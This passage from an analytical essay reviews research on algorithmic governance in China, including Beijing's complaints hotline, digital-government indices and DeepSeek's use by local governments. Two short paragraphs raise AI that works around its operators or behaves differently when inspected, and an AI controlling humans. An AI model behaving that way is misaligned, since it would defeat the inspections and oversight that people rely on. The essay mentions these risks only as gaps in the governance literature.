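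Meng's later work with Zhao Juan and Chang Duofen broadens the subject to AI in general. Their TOPE framework divides AI governance into technology, organisation, policy and ethics, and they use it to compare policy documents from the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. In the abstract of their article, they recommend that every country coordinate the four dimensions and that countries jointly build a linked global system of governance. This is hard to disagree with, but the abstract does not rank the dimensions or explain what to do when, for instance, a policy of rapid adoption conflicts with an ethical objection.

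Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) draw sharper contrasts in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (Paternalistic prevention, night-watchman care and partner-style regulation). They treat the EU as a strict parent who protects basic rights through strong rules, and the US as a night watchman who leaves room for innovation. China and the UK both show features of a "partner" model. Ling and Ma also compare judicial checks, while TOPE has no separate heading for courts, a significant omission if the aim is to learn from cases like SyRI. Policy documents are also limited evidence, since they record what a government intends but provide little information about enforcement.

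Mei's proposals are more concrete. Firms would have to file explanations of their algorithms with the state, inspectors would test algorithms without warning, and the results would be open to observation. Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* (The public governance of algorithmic bias), find that government, business and society have all made some effort to counter bias, but with limited breadth, depth and durability.

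All of this concerns harm from algorithms already in use. *Algorithmic Politics* does not discuss the possibility that humans could lose control of advanced AI. It says that learning algorithms have more autonomy than older tools, but the worry is that officials will lose track of how a decision was made, or that firms will gain too much influence. "Controllability" in this literature mostly means keeping a system's use within bounds. The TOPE abstract likewise refers to risks that accompany the spread of AI applications. An AI system that actively works around its operators would raise different problems, because filing rules and surprise inspections rely on the system behaving the same way whether or not inspectors are looking.

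### Political control and the limits on power

Papagianneas sees smart governance (智慧治理) in China as a project of social and political control, and argues that Marxism-Leninism helps explain the enthusiasm for it. During the reform period, Chinese political and intellectual elites came to believe that society follows objective laws and that science can discover them. On this view, a good decision rests on precise measurement. Leninism adds a party that gathers the scattered opinions of the masses, organises them into policy, and teaches them back to the masses. Papagianneas uses Gueorguiev's term "controlled inclusion" for this use of public participation to strengthen the party's control. Automation lets the party carry out the same process with millions of people at once.

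To see whether Chinese scholars think this way, Papagianneas reviewed 120 articles on smart governance from 2014 to 2021, chosen partly by download count. Most of the scholars assumed that smart technology would improve governance. They tended to treat human decisions as biased and algorithms as objective, and one imagined a "smart governance center" that would collect information and issue directives more or less by itself. Sceptics pointed out that departments with incompatible data standards would stay divided however smart their systems were.

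The review is better evidence of how scholars write than of why officials buy software. Papagianneas selected themes partly because they related to Marxist-Leninist principles, so it isn't surprising that the review found those principles. Papagianneas also notes that Chinese academics use official language to give their proposals authority and protection. Governments with no Leninist tradition have bought many similar systems, as the Dutch cases show. Ideology may explain why China has moved so readily, but it can't be the main reason states in general adopt algorithms.

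Meng's account overlaps with this critique more than the difference in tone suggests. Its social engineering explanation already covers faith in scientific control, and its passage on steering people through design is fairly plainly about control. Papagianneas cites a 2017 study by Meng and colleagues on the point that the Party sets limits on public participation. The two-way drive between enablement and empowerment is also much the same loop as controlled inclusion, although Meng counts the citizen's complaint as a gain for the citizen, while Papagianneas counts it as information for the Party.

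Both readings can be true of the same complaint, but they diverge when citizens want something the leadership does not want to give them. Meng and Wu's framework is poorly suited to such cases because its main actor is "the state". The Party appears in the opening quotation but not in the analysis.

Criticism of algorithmic governance also comes from inside China. Zhang Haizhu and Li Zhixin (2026), in *算法治理逻辑预设中的悖论与范式变革* (Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance), argue that it rests on assumptions that undermine it. Its predictions can be self-fulfilling, as with the police patrols, and it turns political choices into technical ones. They want to "re-politicise" it by putting algorithms under political control. Papagianneas uses "political control" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that the technology helps the Party control society. Zhang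 and Li's proposal would protect citizens only if they had some political influence.

Ren Jiantao, a political scientist who also teaches at Tsinghua, made a broader argument of this kind four years before *Algorithmic Politics*. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, Ren (2020) argues that modern government took its confidence from Newtonian science. It assumes clear causes, predictable effects and measurable results, and so came to value efficiency over justice. New technologies, from AI and gene editing to quantum computing, will replace this certainty with uncertainty. Governments will be tempted to adopt them anyway, for economic growth and control. Ren notes that face recognition makes mistakes and that big data comes with almost no guarantee of privacy, and warns that technology could lead to "over-control and bring society into a state of dead silence".

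The physics is the weakest part of the essay. The uncertainty of an electron's position has no obvious consequences for public administration. Ren also repeats uncorroborated reports that nearly 60 species of aliens live on Earth. But the argument about temptation doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. A government judged on growth and order has good reason to adopt technology that is expected to improve both, and it has little incentive to question whether it should.

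Ren also briefly raises the danger of an AI that has developed to the point of controlling humans, which *Algorithmic Politics* does not mention. Ren lists it among the things that states will have to regulate, alongside human-machine hybrids and people who no longer die, but does not explain how it might come about or how a state could prevent it.

Ren draws on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that societies facing large technological risks can no longer leave decisions to a few leaders and experts. Ren calls for wider rights and democracy, and more ways to constrain power. In Ren's view, centralised states in particular need to stop using technology to control people and use it to benefit them. Ren still regards the state as the only organisation strong enough to guide the technological revolution, and so wants a strong state with firm limits on its power.

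Meng and Wu would agree with much of this. They want algorithms to empower state and society evenly, and they worry about officials who escape responsibility. They differ from Ren on the means, looking to better design of technology and institutions, and they do not say who could force an unwilling government to accept it. Ren distinguishes good governance, which indicators such as economic growth can measure, from good government, which depends on how a state gets and limits its power. Ren argues that a country cannot have the first without the second. If Ren is right, enablement can make a government faster and better informed for years without making it govern well.

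## Studies of Chinese cities, firms and citizens, 2021 to 2026

Much of the evidence on Meng's theory comes from Beijing, where the government has reorganised itself around the 12345 complaints hotline. The hotline passes each case to the local authority, department or utility company responsible. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Pioneers Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2024), the person who complained then evaluates the outcome. Residents and businesses made 24.195 million reports in 2024, roughly one for every person in the city, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

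Two reforms produced this system, and Meng published an article on each in 2021. Meng worked with Zhao Jinxu and Zheng Zhaoyou on the article about the "whistle" reform (吹哨报到), which changed how departments and local offices work together. Meng worked with Huang Zhongbin and Zhang Xiaojin on the article about the hotline reform (接诉即办, roughly "act as soon as a complaint arrives"), which began in 2019.

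### Blowing the whistle

Chinese administration has "lines" and "blocks" (条块). A line is a specialised department, such as environmental protection, with offices at several levels. A block is a territory, such as a subdistrict, with its own leaders. If a resident complains about smoke from a restaurant, the subdistrict office is nearby but has no power to fine anyone. The environmental department can fine the restaurant, but it takes orders from its own superiors and may have other priorities. Under the reform, the subdistrict can "blow the whistle", and the departments it calls have to turn up.

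Meng, Zhao and Zheng treat the reshaping of lines and blocks as a policy experiment and ask whether it makes government more responsive. In such a study, the government, rather than the researcher, decides who gets the treatment and when. If it starts with its best-run subdistricts, these will look more responsive whether or not the reform works. If it starts everywhere at once, the researcher has to compare different years, and any difference may be due to something else that changed in between.

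In a third article, *官员晋升激励会影响政府回应性么* (Do officials' promotion incentives affect government responsiveness?), Zhao Jinxu and Meng (2021) studied the officials themselves. They used data on 1.725 million complaints that Beijing residents made by phone in 2018. The city had called back a random sample of about 281,000 complainants to ask whether the responsible office had contacted them and solved the problem, and whether they were satisfied. Zhao and Meng matched the answers to the careers of the Party secretaries who ran the city's 333 subdistricts and townships and its 16 districts. They expected secretaries with better promotion prospects to try harder. They treated youth, a second post at the next level up, and certain earlier postings as signs of good prospects.

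Zhao and Meng distinguish procedural response, which is how fast an office closes a case and whether it calls the person back, from substantive response, which is whether it solves the problem and leaves the person satisfied. At the subdistrict level, good prospects were associated mainly with procedural response. Subdistricts whose secretary also held a district post closed cases faster and called more people back, but did not solve a clearly larger share of the problems. Younger subdistrict secretaries solved fewer problems but had more satisfied complainants. At the district level, good prospects were associated more with solving problems.

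Zhao and Meng attribute the difference to resources. A subdistrict lacks the legal powers, staff and equipment to fix most problems, so an ambitious subdistrict secretary makes sure that someone calls back promptly, while a district secretary can get a problem such as a broken pipe fixed.

This is plausible, but the regressions behind it are weaker than the size of the data set suggests:

- There are only 16 district secretaries, and the full models include seven variables describing them.
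- The models give every subdistrict its own baseline, which is a standard way to remove lasting local differences. But each subdistrict has one secretary in one year of data, so the baseline should absorb the secretary's age and career along with everything else. It is hard to see what the career variables have left to explain.
- Age enters the models as a curve. With the rounding in the published table, the curve for solved problems could turn anywhere between the ages of about 32 and 96. The secretaries were between 34 and 59, so even the direction of the age effect is uncertain.

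Zhao and Meng note that they studied one city at one point in time. The paper's subtitle names the hotline reform, but the calls date from 2018, and most accounts say the reform began in 2019.

### Software or reorganisation?

Beijing's hotline had collected digital records for years before the 2018 and 2019 reforms, which mostly added rules about who had to answer, how fast, and who would check. So if the city became more responsive, software alone probably didn't cause it.

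Still, the reorganisation might not have worked without the software. The invented figures below show the share of complaints a city resolves under four arrangements.

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Paper records | 50% | 60% |
| Digital records | 53% | 72% |

Going digital alone adds 3 percentage points, and reorganising alone adds 10. Doing both adds 22, which is 9 more than the two separate gains combined. Researchers studying a city like Beijing would see only the bottom row, where records are already digital. They would find a gain of 19 points and attribute all of it to reorganisation, although 9 of those points also depend on the digital records.

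Wang Chaofan's *从分离到统合* (From separation to integration, 2025) provides some evidence for the top row. It traces two decades of administration in Taipingxi, a rural township in western Hubei, and cites Meng's whistle article on the division between lines and blocks. As the central government demanded more work in the countryside, the township government and the local branches of higher departments began to cooperate voluntarily. The branches contributed staff, skills and legal authority. The township government contributed money and organisation, which were harder to replace, and so it came to dominate. Its capacity rose without anything like Beijing's hotline, but so did the risk that it would get out of control. The study covers only one township and does not measure the gain in capacity.

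Liu Jiankun and Zeng Huangfeng studied a different reform, the opening of administrative approval centres, which bring permit procedures together. In *服务型政府建设可以提升政府回应性吗* (Can service-oriented government enhance government responsiveness?), they followed 15 large cities from 2008 to 2017. After opening a centre, cities replied to a larger share of the messages that citizens left on a national online board, though the effect varied by region. Approval centres have little to do with complaints, so Liu and Zeng attribute the improvement to better local institutions in general. However, a city that opens a centre may also have a reforming mayor who would have answered more messages anyway, and a reply is only a procedural response.

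Research on hotlines themselves supports the same conclusion. Wang Zhongqi (2022), in *指派责任制* (Dispatched Responsibility), attributes the responsiveness of Chinese cities to the work order. The hotline turns a call into an order that names the office responsible and sets a deadline, and issues it on behalf of the city government. In *政务热线大数据赋能城市治理创新* (The big-data empowering effect of government hotlines), Ma Liang, Zheng Yueping and Zhang Caiwei (2021) used a 2020 survey and interviews and found that hotlines managed their data fairly well but were still at an early stage in analysing them. If both studies are right, hotlines were already producing results when they had barely begun to find patterns in their data, which is one part of enablement. Beijing's official report on the reform lists "technology enablement" sixth among eight practices, well after Party leadership and the transfer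 of powers to lower levels.

The new organisation also has to include the right level of government. Wu Chunlai and Bao Zhijun's *层级协同与重心适配* (2025), on coordination between levels of government, compared the whistle reform in one Beijing district with a reform in a Zhejiang county. In both places, district or county leaders had to bring departments into line before the people on the ground could cooperate. Beijing did this through administrative procedures, and the Zhejiang county did it by redistributing power between county and township. This fits Zhao and Meng's explanation that subdistricts lack the means to solve problems alone.

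Yan, Zheng and Meng (2025) compared Beijing's hotline with New York City's in the *Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis*, contrasting vertical collaboration, between higher and lower levels, with horizontal collaboration, between bodies of similar rank. The comparison is useful because both cities take huge numbers of calls and use computers to route them, so the technology is less likely to explain a difference in how they respond. But the cities differ in much else, including elections, courts and the press. New Yorkers can vote against the mayor if their complaints aren't resolved, and two cities are too few to separate the effect of that vote from the effect of how each government is organised.

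### Measuring 101 cities

Zhang, Zhao and Meng (2024), in *Governing China in Digit*, built a data set on digital government in 101 municipalities to see how other cities compare with Beijing, which is richer and under closer political scrutiny than almost any other Chinese city. They scored four dimensions: organisations, institutions, capacities and effectiveness. The first two cover what a city has set up to run digital government, the third covers what it can do, and the fourth covers the results.

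Nearly all the cities had put organisations and rules in place, but their capacity and effectiveness differed drastically. Coastal cities had full digital infrastructure and services, while a large majority of inland cities lagged far behind. This gap is the most useful result for Meng's theory. An inland city can copy a coastal city's data bureau and regulations within a year or so, and apparently many did, without gaining the same capacity.

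It also means a single score for each city would be misleading. If one city scores 90 on organisations and institutions and 40 on capacity and effectiveness, and another scores 60 and 70, both average 65, even though the second is more effective despite its weaker institutions. International rankings have a similar weakness. The United Nations rated China's capacity for digital government as "minimal" in 2001 and "very high" by 2021, but its index now covers online services, telecommunications and education, not whether officials act on complaints.

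Zhang and colleagues found two models among the cities. In one, government drives digitisation. In the other, government and society are in balance, which resembles the two-way drive of 2021. Larger cities, cities with a smaller share of government employees, and cities with more business per official tended to be more advanced. Zhang and colleagues describe political factors as a key driver, but the last two measures could just as well reflect a strong private economy. Causation may also run the other way, since a city that automates its paperwork needs fewer officials.

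The differences between cities remain. Zheng Xinyu (2026) interviewed Zhang Xiaojin, Meng's co-author on the hotline study, for the newspaper 中国城市报 (China City News). Zhang said that growth in calls had slowed in many places in 2025, as people took simple business online and left the hotline with harder cases. He said some cities were moving on to more ambitious systems, while many still only answered and forwarded calls. His account agrees with the index but isn't an independent check on it, because he heads the Tsinghua institute for digital government where Meng is deputy director.

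### DeepSeek in local government

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek's technology, according to a think-tank count in China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Beijing introduced an "AI civil servant" that advises businesses on registration and forms at any hour. Guiyang, an inland provincial capital, added the model to its 12345 hotline and to an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid. Shenzhen trained its staff and assured residents that human operators would remain available around the clock.

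Seventy-two governments can't have carefully assessed a new model in under two months, so the count shows how fast they can adopt a tool, not what they gain from it. China Brief also reported that early uses were mostly limited to customer and business services, and that many regions lacked the computing power for more.

In 2025 the State Council's general office issued a new opinion that calls hotlines an important lever for improving services and administrative efficiency, 中国城市报 (2026) reports. In late 2020 the office had called them an "important channel". In March 2026 the same newspaper described remaining problems. Cities had built smart platforms without much thought for their use, and callers had to get through layers of automated voice menus. Hotlines sent cases to the wrong office, and departments passed them back and forth. Grassroots offices had responsibilities without matching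 powers or resources, a problem the whistle reform had set out to fix eight years earlier.

### Companies that build the state's systems

In "Digital Corporatism" (2025), Song Wenjia, Zhang Jingxian and Meng study how the Chinese state builds digital capacity with business. In political science, corporatism is an arrangement in which the state gives a few chosen organisations a privileged position and they accept its guidance in return. Applied to technology, the term implies that some firms gain contracts and access while the state gains abilities it could not develop alone.

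In *Governing Digital China*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion from fieldwork and national surveys. They describe Tencent, Sina, Baidu and Alibaba as consultants and insiders to the state. They call this arrangement "popular corporatism" because they think citizens also influence the outcome from below. If a platform annoys its users, they leave, and the state loses the information and reach it wanted from the platform.

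Guangdong's service platform, Yue Sheng Shi, shows how a government can come to depend on a technology company. The provincial government set it up with Tencent and the three big telecommunications companies, and people reach it through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Ren (2023) reports in *The Double-edged Sword of Digital Governance in China* that the platform opened in May 2018 with just over 140 functions and had more than 2,100 by 2022. The province has the legal authority to drop Tencent, but it would have to persuade tens of millions of residents to get their documents somewhere else.

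Song and Meng (2026) examine another arrangement in "The Emergence of Local Digital Platform Vehicles in China", in *The China Quarterly*. The name echoes the local government financing vehicle, a company that a Chinese local government sets up to borrow money and build infrastructure on its behalf. A digital equivalent could hire engineers outside civil-service pay scales while leaving the government in control, which would place it between buying a system and building one in-house. Financing vehicles built many roads, but they also ran up debts that did not appear in local budgets. A government could likewise come to depend on a technology company it owns without understanding how that company works.

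Chinese AI firms may depend on the state less than people often assume. Cheng (2025) found that legal and institutional restrictions limit the data local governments share when they buy AI, and that companies often have reasons to prefer other data, contrary to the common argument that they benefit from unlimited government data. Local governments also tend to steer AI firms with money rather than commands. The central state has bought influence too. According to Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, the National AI Fund holds a small stake with voting rights in DeepSeek. Yuan and Zhao (2025), in *Neither “Platformization” Nor “Infrastructuralization”*, find friction among the state, its local agents and platform companies in Zhejiang, so even privileged partners do not necessarily want the same things.

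Officials have to use software inside a hierarchy, whoever writes it. Tang Meng and Meng Tianguang return to this subject in a 2026 article, "Revisiting digital bureaucracy" (重访数字科层制). Meng's 2021 model expected digital technology to flatten the hierarchy, and it does for a person who calls the 12345 hotline, because the call goes straight to the city. It may do the opposite for the subdistrict official, who receives the work order from above with a deadline and whose subdistrict the city ranks against all the others. Wu (2026), in *The politics of platformization*, traces the Chinese idea of "platformisation" to public administration and finds that officials later applied it to the regulation of private platforms. That history suggests that the hotline is mainly a case of the bureaucracy adopting technology that suited it, rather than being transformed by technology.

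### What citizens think of it

Two studies from 2026 concern the public. Zhang, Cao and Meng ran an experiment on AI-assisted decisions and popular legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that a government has the right to decide. Researchers running an experiment control what people learn about a decision, so they know what caused a difference between groups. But participants don't risk losing a pension or a school place, and people who approve of AI assistance in a description may feel differently when a system turns down their own application. Participants also may not answer candidly, and Meng's 2017 survey of leaders hid individual answers for this reason.

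"Consensus vs divide", by Zhang, Wang and Meng, compares how elites and the mass public see digital governance. The comparison matters because officials choose the systems that citizens have to use. Both groups could approve of digital government even if officials want shorter processing times and citizens want a person who will listen. To detect such a difference, a survey has to ask about particular features and what people would give up for them.

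Some evidence links convenience with trust in the state. Stockmann and Luo told the Sinica Podcast that residents trust the state most where Alipay, Alibaba's payment app, is most embedded in daily life. But Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, is rich and coastal and has good public services, so people there have other reasons to be content.

Ren Zhe, a researcher at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, accepts that digital services have made people's lives easier. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese citizen who needed a certificate might have to visit several offices, and a mistake in one document meant starting again. By 2017, about 94% of counties had service centres, and satisfaction with government had risen. Ren argues that this success changed how officials understood governing. They competed to reduce procedures to one visit or none, and questions that people should have debated became technical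 tasks. In Ren's view, the concern for efficiency displaced slower but more meaningful exchanges between the state and the people.

Ren relies mainly on the official response to two scandals in 2022. When a hacker offered for sale what was said to be a Shanghai police database on around a billion people, the official media did not report it. In the Henan health-code case, Ren says, officials dealt with the people who raised the problem instead of the problem. These are serious failures of accountability, but Ren's evidence doesn't show that efficiency caused them. Chinese officials also kept embarrassing news quiet before government services were digitized. Ren has no measure of how meaningful exchanges between the state and citizens were in earlier decades, and the queues of the 1990s don't suggest that they were more meaningful then.

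The argument works better for complaints than for certificates. A faster procedure takes nothing away from someone renewing a passport, but someone complaining about a demolition order may want to dispute the decision itself, and a hotline that measures speed, callbacks and satisfaction has no obvious way to record that the caller was right. Zhao and Meng's Beijing results hint at what Ren fears, since some subdistricts solved fewer problems but pleased more people. The age estimates are too uncertain to prove it, but the city already has the data for a better test. It could call back, six months later, the people who said they were satisfied although nobody had solved their problem.
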